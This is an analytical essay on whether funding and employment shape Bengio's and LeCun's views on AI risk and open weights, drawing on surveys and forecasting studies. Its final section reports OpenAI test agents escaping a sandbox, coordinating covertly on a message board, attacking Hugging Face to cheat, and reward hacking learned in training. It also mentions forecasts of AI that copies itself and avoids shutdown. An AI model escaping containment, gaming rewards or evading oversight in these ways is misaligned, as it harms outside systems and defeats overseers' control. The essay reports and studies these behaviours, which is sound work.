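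*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), an experiment by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues, found that having a side hindered agreement mainly when people knew their side before they interpreted the evidence. Pairs of students read the same documents about a motorcyclist who was suing a driver for $100,000. One student then bargained for the motorcyclist and the other for the driver, and delay cost them both money. When the students knew their roles before reading the documents, 28% of the pairs failed to agree, compared with 6% when they learned their roles afterwards.

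This suggests checking what Bengio and LeCun believed before they had institutional interests at stake. A scientist who forms an opinion before finding a sponsor for it is better placed to judge the evidence fairly than one who finds the sponsor first.

Besides pay, a large company gives its researchers access to unpublished models and the computing power to experiment with them, and they may hesitate to lose either. The job also determines whom they talk to every day. LeCun spent twelve years at Meta, which builds products for billions of people, while the staff of LawZero look for ways AI could go wrong. People in each environment see plenty of true examples that support one side of the argument.

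Self-image may be an even stronger influence on scientists who are already famous and financially secure. In a 2023 essay on the psychology of the dispute, Bengio wrote that most people want to see themselves as "fundamentally good", so it hurts to suspect that their work could be very destructive. He admitted that he had ignored this possibility for years, and he warned that confirmation bias and self-serving bias could affect people on both sides, including himself. In an open letter of October 2026, he wrote more bluntly that he had fallen into "the trap of motivated reasoning", believing what he needed to believe in order to keep doing work he loved.

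That confession supports the idea that interests affect what AI researchers believe. It is weaker evidence about LeCun, because people often attribute their former opinions to bias once they have changed their minds. Someone who no longer believed in an AI catastrophe could similarly say they had believed in it because they enjoyed feeling that they were saving the world.

LeCun makes a similar argument about many people in AI safety. He told Forlini that they "usually have an agenda to push", and explained that he meant effective altruists. He called the movement "super toxic" and said paranoia led its followers in AI laboratories to make poor decisions. He also pointed to family connections. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Dario Amodei denies being an effective altruist.

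The connections are real and extend to Bengio, since Open Philanthropy helped launch LawZero. But they do not show that the shared belief is false. People who think that AI might kill everyone would naturally work together, fund one another and sometimes marry. They may hold the belief because they persuaded one another, or because they examined the evidence.

### Selection effects

Institutions also end up with like-minded people without changing anyone's mind. Suppose that 100 researchers are worried about catastrophe and 100 are not. A company building frontier models hires 50 of them. Most of the worried ones never apply, so the company takes 40 unworried researchers and 10 worried ones. A survey would then find that 80% of its researchers were unworried, compared with 40% of those who worked elsewhere. It would look as if the company's money had changed its researchers' opinions, although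 nobody's opinion had changed. All surveys that compare researchers in industry with those in universities have this problem.

If Bengio's letter succeeded, it would strengthen the effect, because a larger share of the staff remaining at the frontier companies would be unworried. He told his readers that LawZero and others like it lack "time, and people like you". He was asking his competitors' employees to resign while his own laboratory was hiring. That is a conflict of interest, though an open one, and many of those employees would probably have to take a pay cut to follow his advice.

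Investors and donors also select founders who already hold particular beliefs. LeCun had concluded by 2022 that language models were not enough, and he started a company based on that conclusion in 2025. Bengio concluded that AI agents were dangerous and then founded a laboratory to build an alternative. Although both men's beliefs came before the funding, the money could still affect what happens next, because a founder who has hired staff and promised results will find it much harder to announce that the idea was wrong.

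### What research on funding has found

The best evidence on whether money changes scientific conclusions comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017), combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by funding source. Studies paid for by manufacturers were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 of every 100 company studies would too.

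The company studies did at least as well as the others on the usual checks of method, such as whether patients and doctors knew who was getting the real drug. The reviewers suspected that the bias came in elsewhere. A company can bias a study without reporting any false numbers by comparing its drug with a weak dose of a competitor's, measuring the outcomes most likely to look good, or leaving disappointing results unpublished.

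A similar bias is plausible in AI. LeCun often judges language models by what they cannot do in the physical world, such as clearing a table, and by that measure they look weak. LawZero's researchers look for deception and other dangerous behaviour in the same models, and find some. The two sides can form different views of the models even if both report their findings accurately.

Direct evidence about industry funding of AI research covers who receives the money more than what effect it has. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined computer science professors at four leading North American universities. Of those whose funding they could trace, more than half had received money directly from large technology companies. Abdalla and Abdalla compared this with the tobacco industry's support for research, and argued that funding helps companies find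 academics who already hold convenient views and make them more prominent. If so, a company can benefit from funding academics without changing what they say.

The comparison with tobacco has limits. Cigarette companies paid for research to create doubt about a harm that other scientists had already demonstrated, whereas nobody has demonstrated that AI will cause a catastrophe. The Abdallas also did not measure whether funded professors reached different conclusions from unfunded ones.

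Both studies concern companies, so they provide little evidence about LawZero's donors. A foundation that worries about extinction does not profit when a scientist agrees with it, but it may still prefer to pay for research that confirms its fears. This effect could be as large as the one in medicine, or larger, but nobody seems to have measured it. The medical figure also describes a tendency across thousands of studies. If company funding raises the chance of a favourable result from 50% to 64%, most of the favourable results would have appeared without it.

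### LeCun before and after Meta

LeCun supported open research well before Facebook hired him. In 1998 he and two colleagues posted MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits that researchers around the world used to test their programs. He and Léon Bottou developed Lush, a programming language for machine learning, and released it as free software in the early 2000s. He also wanted scientists to publish papers and reviews openly. In 2013 he and Bengio founded the International Conference on Learning Representations, which posted its peer reviews publicly.

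LeCun had personal reasons to dislike closed technology. AT&T, where he worked in the 1980s and 1990s, patented his best-known invention, convolutional networks, an early design for recognising images. When the company broke up, the patents went to NCR, a spin-off that owned them for years but made little use of them.

LeCun says he accepted Zuckerberg's offer in 2013 on condition that the new laboratory would do its research in the open. He therefore valued openness before he joined Meta. He probably helped persuade the company to adopt it, and Zuckerberg probably went along for as long as it suited the business.

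Meta changed course in 2025. In July Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". According to The Decoder, Meta also tightened its control over research publications, and LeCun lost influence to a new Superintelligence Lab and struggled to get money for basic research. He announced in November that he was leaving. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, its first flagship model with fully closed weights (Voss, 2026, *Large Language Models Proved Smaller Can Win*).

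Meta's retreat from open models was not complete. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Meta would not say whether it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3. Six weeks later, Meta published the weights of another model, the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) reports that Meta gave the model extra safety training and said it met the thresholds of its internal risk framework. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) calls it the strongest American open model by a considerable margin. But *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta kept a more advanced system, Muse Wonder, for itself.

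Meta has thus been for or against openness depending on the model and the year, much as one would expect of a business. LeCun's opinion has hardly changed. He was still calling for a shared open model at the UN in June 2026, when he no longer worked for Meta and Meta's flagship model was closed. If he had merely been repeating his employer's line, he would probably have become more cautious when Zuckerberg did.

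LeCun's departure from Meta is less convincing as proof that he acted on principle, because he could have left for other reasons. Meta was spending billions on the language models that he considered a dead end, and The Decoder reports political differences with Zuckerberg, who supported some of the Trump administration's economic policy while LeCun criticised the administration. LeCun also moved directly to a company that promises to work through open source and can gain from it, because open research attracts good scientists and brings in free improvements from outside.

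LeCun's support for openness predates his time at Facebook (now Meta), but his best-known arguments against an AI takeover date from his years there. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, which evolved separately in some social animals. Meta had no Llama models to protect at that time, but like every large technology company it had an interest in the public trusting AI. His claim that people exaggerate the dangers of misuse became important only after Meta began releasing powerful models. So Meta cannot have given him his belief in openness, but it may have made him less inclined to look for reasons to limit it.

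### Bengio's change of mind

Bengio used to take openness for granted as well. His laboratory in Montreal developed Theano, one of the first widely used software libraries for deep learning, and gave it away. In his 2023 essay, he recalled that it had "never even crossed my mind" that some code should not be in everyone's hands.

By then, Bengio had read a draft of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's 2019 book about losing control of AI. He followed the reasoning but still believed that AI research was good for society on balance, and human-level AI seemed decades or even centuries away. When ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, he first looked for its mistakes and was reassured to find some, but he grew more impressed over the next month or two. GPT-4 then showed progress in deliberate reasoning, apparently without a fundamentally new idea. Bengio had been working for more than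 two years on his own method for closing the remaining gap in reasoning, so he had grounds to think it might close soon.

In March 2023 Bengio signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced AI (Fortune, 2023). LawZero was founded more than two years later, so its money cannot have caused his change of view.

Some of its donors had been in contact with Bengio much earlier. The Future of Life Institute organised the pause letter. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $2.4 million for AI safety research in Montreal, including $1.6 million for Bengio and his co-investigators. The other $800,000 went to two professors at McGill University, one of whom, Joelle Pineau, joined Facebook that year and later led FAIR. A critic could say that safety donors had been cultivating Bengio for years, but he went on playing down the risk for more than five years after the grant,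 so if the money changed his views, it did so slowly. LeCun also had early contact with the Future of Life Institute. He signed its 2015 letter on making AI robust and beneficial, as did Bengio and Hinton.

It was in Bengio's interest in early 2023 to say nothing. He had built his reputation on deep learning, and he was now telling the public that it might lead to disaster. He also found it painful to consider that he might have spent his career on something harmful. Testimony against one's own interest usually deserves extra weight, as when a salesman admits that his product has a fault.

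Bengio's risk was limited, though. He had a permanent university post and Element AI had already been sold, so his warnings did not threaten his income. They soon brought him a new kind of prominence. In November 2023 the British government chose him to chair the international report on AI safety, and he has since addressed the UN Security Council and raised a great deal of money. He would now lose a lot if he announced that the danger had been a false alarm.

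His interests therefore cannot explain why he changed his mind, but they could make him less likely to change it back. They could also make him too hopeful about his own remedy. In October 2026 he wrote that he had "never been more confident" that AI could remain under human control, while he was seeking billions of dollars to build the system meant to keep it there. He still considers the companies' systems dangerous, and both opinions are convenient for someone raising money for an alternative.

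Bengio has become warier of releasing the weights of capable models, even though his laboratory benefits from open models. The ones he praised in his 2025 talk save his group the cost of training its own.

### Hinton at Google and Jordan in Paris

Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun, is a useful comparison because he spent about as long in industry as LeCun did. Google bought his small company for $44 million in 2013, and he worked at Google part-time for a decade. In early 2023 he concluded that AI might soon become more intelligent than people, partly because identical digital systems can copy what they learn directly to one another, while people have to pass on knowledge slowly through speech. He resigned that spring, at 75, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers without having to consider the effect on Google.

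Hinton began to worry about AI while Google was still paying him, so ten years of working for a large technology company do not prevent a scientist from becoming alarmed. He also did not need a safety laboratory of his own to become alarmed. He is still worried, and *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports his warning that AI systems may derive subgoals that make them want to get rid of people.

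But Hinton also felt that he could not speak freely until he had left Google, even though he said the company had acted very responsibly. This is good evidence that employers affect what scientists say in public, even when they do not affect what those scientists think. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and has, if anything, become harsher about warnings of catastrophe, so he was evidently not hiding fears out of loyalty to the company.

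Hinton has compared publishing the weights of large models to selling nuclear weapons in an electronics shop. That view suits his former employer, Google, which keeps its most capable models closed. Anyone who thinks Meta's strategy explains LeCun's view should also suspect that Google's explains Hinton's, but that seems unlikely because Hinton gave up his job to criticise the industry.

Michael I. Jordan is a pioneer of machine learning who supervised Bengio's postdoctoral work in the early 1990s. For *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, Cerf (2026) interviewed him in Paris, where he now works full-time at Inria, a public research institute. Jordan calls superintelligence a "science-fiction term" and thinks it very harmful that talk of extinction dominates public discussion. He has worked with Amazon, but he does not run a company whose value depends on open weights, and he is about as dismissive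 of the idea of an AI takeover as LeCun is.

Hinton and Jordan show that a scientist can reach Bengio's or LeCun's view of the danger without sharing his employer. Two cases are too few to show how common this is. They also concern beliefs about danger more than policy, since someone who dismisses the risk of an AI takeover may still want strict rules for other reasons.

### How much a motive should count

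Knowing that a scientist has a motive should change how much weight we give to that scientist's word. Suppose we have no idea whether a model is safe to publish, so we start at 50%, and a scientist tells us that it is safe. The odds that it really is safe should then change as follows:

new odds = old odds × *P*(says "safe" if it is safe) / *P*(says "safe" if it is dangerous).

An independent scientist might call a safe model safe 80% of the time and a dangerous one safe 20% of the time. If we start out thinking a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, hearing this scientist call it safe raises the probability that it is safe from 50% to 80%. A scientist who works for the developer might call a safe model safe 95% of the time and a dangerous one safe 80% of the time. The same statement from this scientist raises the probability only to about 54%. The developer's scientist may be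 right, but the statement is weak evidence.

This discount applies to claims we have to take on trust, such as LeCun's estimate that the risk of extinction is below 0.01% or Bengio's that the risk of catastrophe was about 20%. It does not apply to arguments we can check for ourselves. Bengio's argument that a capable AI will find loopholes in its instructions would be just as good if a lobbyist had written it, and Nvidia's stake in AMI Labs does not weaken LeCun's point that a few companies could end up controlling most people's information.

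Pointing to institutional interests also does little to explain why Bengio and LeCun said what they did, because critics could have found a self-interested motive for whatever they said. If LeCun had asked for strict rules on language-model agents, critics would have said that he was trying to get the government to remove his rivals, since the rules would benefit AMI Labs by holding back its competitors. If Bengio had defended the free release of every model, they would have pointed out that LawZero saves money by using such models.

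LeCun's and Bengio's interests are most likely to mislead them about their own inventions. LeCun has about a billion dollars to show that a planner with a world model can be safe, and Bengio has been promised more than $200 million to show the same of an honest predictor. Both will choose which experiments to run and which results to publish, as drug companies do. Medical researchers have to register a trial before it starts, so that they cannot quietly change what they set out to measure. AMI Labs and LawZero could register their experiments in the same way, and let outsiders with no money in either design choose some of the tests.

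## What studies of expert disagreement show

The views of a few individuals such as Hinton and Jordan don't show what experts in general think, so studies of larger groups are useful. Researchers have analysed how experts argue about AI risk, surveyed experts in different jobs, and paid people who disagreed to spend two months working out why.

### Facts, causes and values in arguments about risk

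Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews about science and technology, said about AI between April 2018 and March 2026. They broke each argument into a conclusion and its premises, and sorted the premises into five types. An invented argument against publishing a model could contain all five:

- Factual: the model knows a great deal about viruses.
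- Forecast: terrorists will download it.
- Causal: its advice would make an attack more likely to succeed.
- Definitional: publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it.
- Evaluative: a successful attack would be worse than slower research.

The hundreds of interviews were too many to analyze by hand, so the researchers used language models. DeepSeek and Claude extracted the arguments separately, then GPT-4.1 compared the two versions and produced a final one. This gave 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects. Of these, 209 concerned existential risk; 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral.

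The researchers then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one. After they removed 40 pairs in which both conclusions came from the same person, 9,182 remained. They used the models to judge whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions in each pair. By this test, the conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of pairs, compared with 37% in the debate about jobs and 26% in the debate about AI and human relationships.

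Finally, the models identified the premises on which each pair disagreed and separated the root disagreements from those that would disappear if the speakers settled a root. The table compares the root disagreements with the premises in the arguments.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
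| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | 5.5% | 4.0% |

The speakers relied heavily on facts but rarely disputed each other's facts. Two-thirds of the root disagreements were about what AI will do or about cause and effect, and only a ninth were about values. These proportions are the best statistical support for the view that technical beliefs divide the two sides. Two doctoral students checked the extraction and accepted 196 of 200 arguments without reservation, but they did not check how the models classified the disagreements.

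### LeCun and Yampolskiy

LeCun is one of the paper's main examples. Koçak and colleagues compare his March 2024 interview with one given that June by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. Yampolskiy has put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%. He told Fridman that controlling a superintelligent system permanently was effectively impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine. LeCun said that people overstated the catastrophic risks and that gradual development and countermeasures could manage them.

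The models identified seven disagreements between LeCun and Yampolskiy, including three root disagreements. The first was about how AI will develop. LeCun expects it to improve gradually, reaching the intelligence of a cat first, so that engineers can add guardrails as they go. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep improving and eventually modify themselves. The second was causal. LeCun thinks good AI systems could stop rogue ones, while Yampolskiy answers that nobody gets a second chance after extinction. The third was factual. LeCun says people have always found countermeasures to new technologies, and Yampolskiy denies that this history applies to a disaster from which nobody recovers. The other four disagreements, including the one over LeCun's comparison with jet engines, all followed from the first.

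Bengio is less pessimistic than Yampolskiy because he believes people can build controllable AI. But he shares Yampolskiy's doubts about good AIs stopping bad ones and about recovering from a mistake, so he probably also disagrees with LeCun on at least two of the three root issues. The podcast can't confirm this because Fridman interviewed Bengio in 2018, more than four years before Bengio changed his mind about the danger.

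LeCun also claimed that language models give no meaningful help with biological or chemical weapons beyond what search engines and libraries already offer, and that breakthroughs spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. The comparison records no disagreement on either claim because Yampolskiy was arguing about control and did not address them. Bengio disputes both claims, which are more relevant to open weights than anything LeCun and Yampolskiy disagreed about.

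### Values that speakers leave unstated

Koçak and colleagues conclude that LeCun's and Yampolskiy's values do not clash, because both treat human extinction as unacceptable. No doubt both do, but the arguments the models extracted contain no evaluative premises, so the models had no values to compare. Two people who agree that extinction is unacceptable can also accept different chances of it.

The two conclusions may be compatible. Someone could agree with Yampolskiy that permanent safety is impossible to guarantee and with LeCun that the risk is manageable. Engineers can't guarantee that no airliner will ever crash, but they manage the risks of flying well enough for most passengers. Whether managing a risk without a guarantee is good enough depends partly on how much assurance a person demands, which is the problem of inductive risk. The models recorded the dispute only as one about forecasts,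 causes and facts.

Overall, speakers left 42.5% of their evaluative premises unstated, compared with 9% of factual premises and 5% of forecasts. The models inferred the unstated premises from what a speaker must have assumed for the argument to make sense. Koçak and colleagues therefore reply to critics that their method counts unstated values. But the method can recover only the values that an argument needs. The argument that AI is dangerous because it could kill everyone needs the premise that killing everyone is bad, but not a view on how many deaths would justify giving a few companies control of AI.

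People may also give reasons that did not persuade them. Someone who wants to convince Fridman's audience will look for facts and causes that a stranger might accept, even if loyalty to colleagues or a dislike of being told what to do matters more to them. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning people express may differ from the private reasoning behind their opinions.

Disputes about the burden of proof are especially hard to classify. The investor Marc Andreessen told Fridman that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, and the models labelled this as an evaluative premise. LeCun reasons similarly when he asks for a system that can rival a cat before anyone debates extinction. The researchers also counted disagreements about whether a risk estimate was solid enough to act on as disagreements about values. They concede that their five types do not properly separate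 disagreements about the world from disagreements about what counts as good evidence.

### Employers and opinions

If institutional interests shape what experts believe, people in different jobs should answer the same questions differently. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students in AI, who rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

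The answers formed two clusters. People who thought that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always turn off a badly behaved AI. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. The other cluster is the "uncontrollable agent" view, that advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control and that researchers should worry about catastrophe. The clusters are correlations between answers, so some experts may not fit either one.

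Bengio and LeCun fit badly into a division between those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. LeCun is building agents that he expects people to control, and Bengio's remedy for uncontrollable agents is a tool without goals.

Average agreement with the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 3.57 for people in industry, 3.27 for academics and 1.57 for AI safety researchers. The gap between industry and academia is in the direction the interests explanation predicts, but it is very small. The published averages are consistent with groups of about 14 people in industry, 55 academics and 7 safety researchers. With answers this varied, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.30 between the first two groups about 40% of the time. The gap was reversed on some other questions, with industry respondents less likely than academics to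 say that safety work wastes time or that human-level AI is too far away to worry about.

The safety researchers differed from everyone else by far more than chance would explain, even though there were so few of them. But a selection effect is most likely in this group, since someone who thinks the risks are overstated has little reason to make a career of reducing them. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and those with strong feelings about AI risk may have been more likely to do so.

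Field suggests that many sceptics are unfamiliar with the research. Among respondents who knew little about scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, 41% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 15% of those who knew the subject well. The difference could also arise because worried people read more about safety. When Field gave respondents a short passage to read, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and an ordinary news article, their opinions barely changed. Unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain LeCun's views, since he debated with Stuart Russell in 2019 whether AI systems would tend to resist being switched off.

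Larger samples do show that experts' views differ by employer, though not always in the same direction. In the podcast data, after adjusting for topic, the odds that a conclusion was pessimistic rather than neutral were 43% lower for industry leaders than for academics, and 47% lower for guests who combined academic and industry work, as LeCun did at Meta. These figures cover topics ranging from unemployment to AI companions, and Fridman chose whom to invite.

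Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, found a different pattern. In August and September 2025 they interviewed 25 leading researchers about AI that automates AI research and so speeds up its own improvement. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the frontier laboratories, whose employers had the most to lose from alarming the public. Even so, 20 of the 25 named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks.

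LeCun would say that these employers gain from making AI sound powerful. The laboratory researchers might answer that they had seen stronger models than the academics had. People who expected explosive growth may also have joined the laboratories because they wanted to be there when it happened. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to question the same people before and after they changed jobs.

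### Two months of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute studied whether people who disagreed about AI risk could identify the source of their disagreement. It recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other specialists, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study and later helped to launch LawZero.

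*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project in which participants read background material, argued online and met in pairs every two weeks. A journal version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could accurately summarise the other's best arguments.

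The two groups still disagreed. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six who lowered their estimates said this was because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously. Bengio's 2023 estimate of 20% matches the concerned group's final median, although he was using "catastrophe" more loosely. LeCun's upper limit of 0.01% is a twelfth of the sceptics' final median.

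The participants also looked for cruxes, events before 2030 that would change their estimates. They eventually made forecasts on 37 questions, nearly all about events by 2030, and the table gives the median answers to some of them.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens (concerned / sceptics) | Concerned group's estimate of catastrophe (if it happens / if not) | Sceptics' estimate (if it happens / if not) |
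|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find AI that can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their minds | 30% / 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Major powers go to war | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Technology that could cause extinction advances | 40% / 20% | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
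| Government requires tests before AI deployment | 80% / 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

Learning the answer to the question about AI that copies itself and avoids shutdown would narrow the gap between the sides most. For a typical pair of opponents, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that it would reduce the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, or by roughly 5%. A positive answer would multiply the typical sceptic's estimate by ten, but sceptics thought one very unlikely, so it has little effect on the average.

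Part of the reason is mathematical. A consistent forecaster's present estimate has to equal the average of the possible future ones:

*P*(catastrophe) = *P*(event) × *P*(catastrophe if the event happens) + *P*(no event) × *P*(catastrophe if it does not).

A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of learning something that would raise that estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. People who are almost certain of something expect to remain almost certain, so the small effect of each crux does not prove that sceptics would ignore surprising evidence.

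The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The concerned group put the chance of AI severely harming humanity within the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Bengio and LeCun's disagreement is also partly about timing, but unlike these sceptics, LeCun dismisses an AI takeover altogether.

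Rosenberg and colleagues traced some of the disagreement to general assumptions about how the world works. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. Their opponents started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. LeCun's attitude to evidence resembles the sceptics', and Bengio's is closer to their opponents'.

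Neither starting point guarantees good forecasts. In the same institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, about five years earlier than the experts expected and ten years earlier than the superforecasters did. Yet the 2023 participants considered progress in many AI capabilities to be weak evidence about catastrophe, so by their own account a surprise of this kind should not have changed their views much.

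Each group expected to learn a lot from its own peers. Of all the events considered, sceptics expected to learn most if superforecasters changed their minds. Among the events due by 2030, the concerned group expected to learn most if respected alignment researchers, who study how to make AI do what people intend, changed their minds. That may be sensible, since a trusted colleague who changes position has probably seen new evidence. It also means that two communities can disagree for a long time while each waits for its own members to change position first.

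Koçak and colleagues cite the project as independent evidence that the dispute is not mainly moral, arguing that hidden values had ample opportunity to emerge during months of discussion. I expect such values to emerge mostly when people discuss what to do, whereas this project asked people to estimate a probability. A crux also had to be an event that someone could forecast, so a statement like "I care more about freedom than you do" could not have qualified.

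### From risk to policy

None of these three studies included a question on whether developers should publish the weights of powerful models, but they contain some hints about how opinions on risk relate to opinions on policy.

One of the 2023 sceptics wrote that governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as they would to a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". The median sceptic put the chance of such a disaster before 2100 at 1%, and the median concerned participant put it at 32%. This sceptic therefore agreed with Bengio about how governments should respond, despite disagreeing with his side about the probability. Many other sceptics also found their own low estimates worryingly high.

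The answers to the project's question about AI regulation suggest the same thing. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk of catastrophe was 18% if the regulation passed by 2030 and about 28% if it did not. The sceptics' estimates were 0.10% and 0.14%. Both groups put the risk about a third lower with regulation. If they attributed that difference to the laws themselves, they agreed on the share of the risk that regulation removes and disagreed only about how much risk there was. That interpretation is doubtful, because most participants seem to have been considering what else would be true of a world that passed such laws.

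Field found that people who wanted human-level AI soon tended to think they could always turn it off, averaging 3.4 on the five-point scale, while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. Beliefs about control may shape people's policy preferences, but people who look forward to advanced AI for other reasons may also be quicker to accept that it can be turned off.

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the largest recent survey to ask experts directly about regulation. It covered 1,013 people who had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them. Three-quarters expected AI to benefit them personally, but the experts overall were more likely to worry that the US government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far, with 21% unsure. Experts can evidently be optimistic about AI without sharing LeCun's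 views on regulation.

Experts' answers differed more by employer on a question about trust. Pew Research Center found that 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Company staff may know their colleagues better or may not want to think badly of them, and people who distrust companies may prefer to work elsewhere. Bengio fits the university pattern. LeCun distrusted OpenAI and Anthropic while working for a competitor, but the survey could not show that kind of distrust because it asked about companies in general.

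Values also become easier to see when people argue about what someone should do. Koçak and colleagues compared Sam Altman with the investor Ray Dalio, who both expected AI to eliminate many jobs. Two of their four root disagreements were causal, such as whether the gains would be widely shared. The other two were evaluative, including whether a change that helps people on average still calls for urgent government action. This was only one pair, and only 7% of roots in the whole debate about jobs were evaluative. But Bengio and LeCun also disagree about government action, so a comparison limited to the chance of extinction probably understates the role of their values. The podcast data include 157 conclusions about regulation and 138 about concentration of power, but the researchers have not compared these in pairs.

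## How each man has responded to new evidence, and what would move him

Surveys compare many people at one moment, so they cannot show whether Bengio or LeCun changes his mind when the facts change. The events of 2026 give some evidence. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. In November, a mathematician working with an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers.

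### Two readings of the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to exploit a known flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that it had turned off some of its usual safeguards for the test to see the most the models could do. The agents were supposed to have no direct access to the internet, but they found a way to reach it, and many then attacked Hugging Face in search of something that would help them cheat.

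LeCun told Forlini that such incidents were "totally preventable" and that the sandboxes had been "leaky and horribly designed". He blamed the engineers because, in his view, the agents had done the task they were given.

When Bengio told AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI, he was partly describing what the companies thought. In the full sentence, as The Korea Times printed it, he said there was a reason the companies were saying "this is going too fast, that we're losing control". He added that people like him had long expected this. In an essay a few days earlier, he wrote that the agents in recent incidents had "coordinated toward goals nobody had specified".

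These readings conflict less than they seem to. A badly built sandbox explains how the agents got out. It doesn't explain why they tried.

### What the investigations found

LeCun is right about the sandbox. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June to agents using an improvised message board to move through its network. The staff on call let the test continue. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, makes much the same criticism as LeCun from a security engineer's point of view. Engineers have known for decades that attackers eventually get through sandboxes, so they put further defences behind them. OpenAI instead let all its supposedly isolated agents reach one shared component that had network access.

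LeCun's other claim, that the agents did exactly what they had been asked to do, is more doubtful. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concluded that they "were not trying to do the task as OpenAI had intended". They were looking for ways to get credit without doing the work. If LeCun means only that they obeyed the literal instruction, which was to produce the hidden data, he is describing the problem in Bengio's loophole argument, where a system satisfies the letter of its instructions but defeats their purpose.

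The pattern of cheating also seems to fit Bengio's argument that a system searches for loopholes when it cannot easily reach its goal within the rules. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board.

OpenAI found that cheating had already increased during the models' training, before the test, because it sometimes earned them a reward. In one training exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and was rewarded. A better sandbox would have contained the agents, but it would not have removed the tendency to cheat that they had learned in training.

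Other findings favour LeCun. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, the agents' tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Their behaviour evidently depended heavily on how people had set them up. But if a hundredfold reduction cut the rate of attacks from one run in ten to one in a thousand, a company that carried out a million runs would still face 1,000 attacks.

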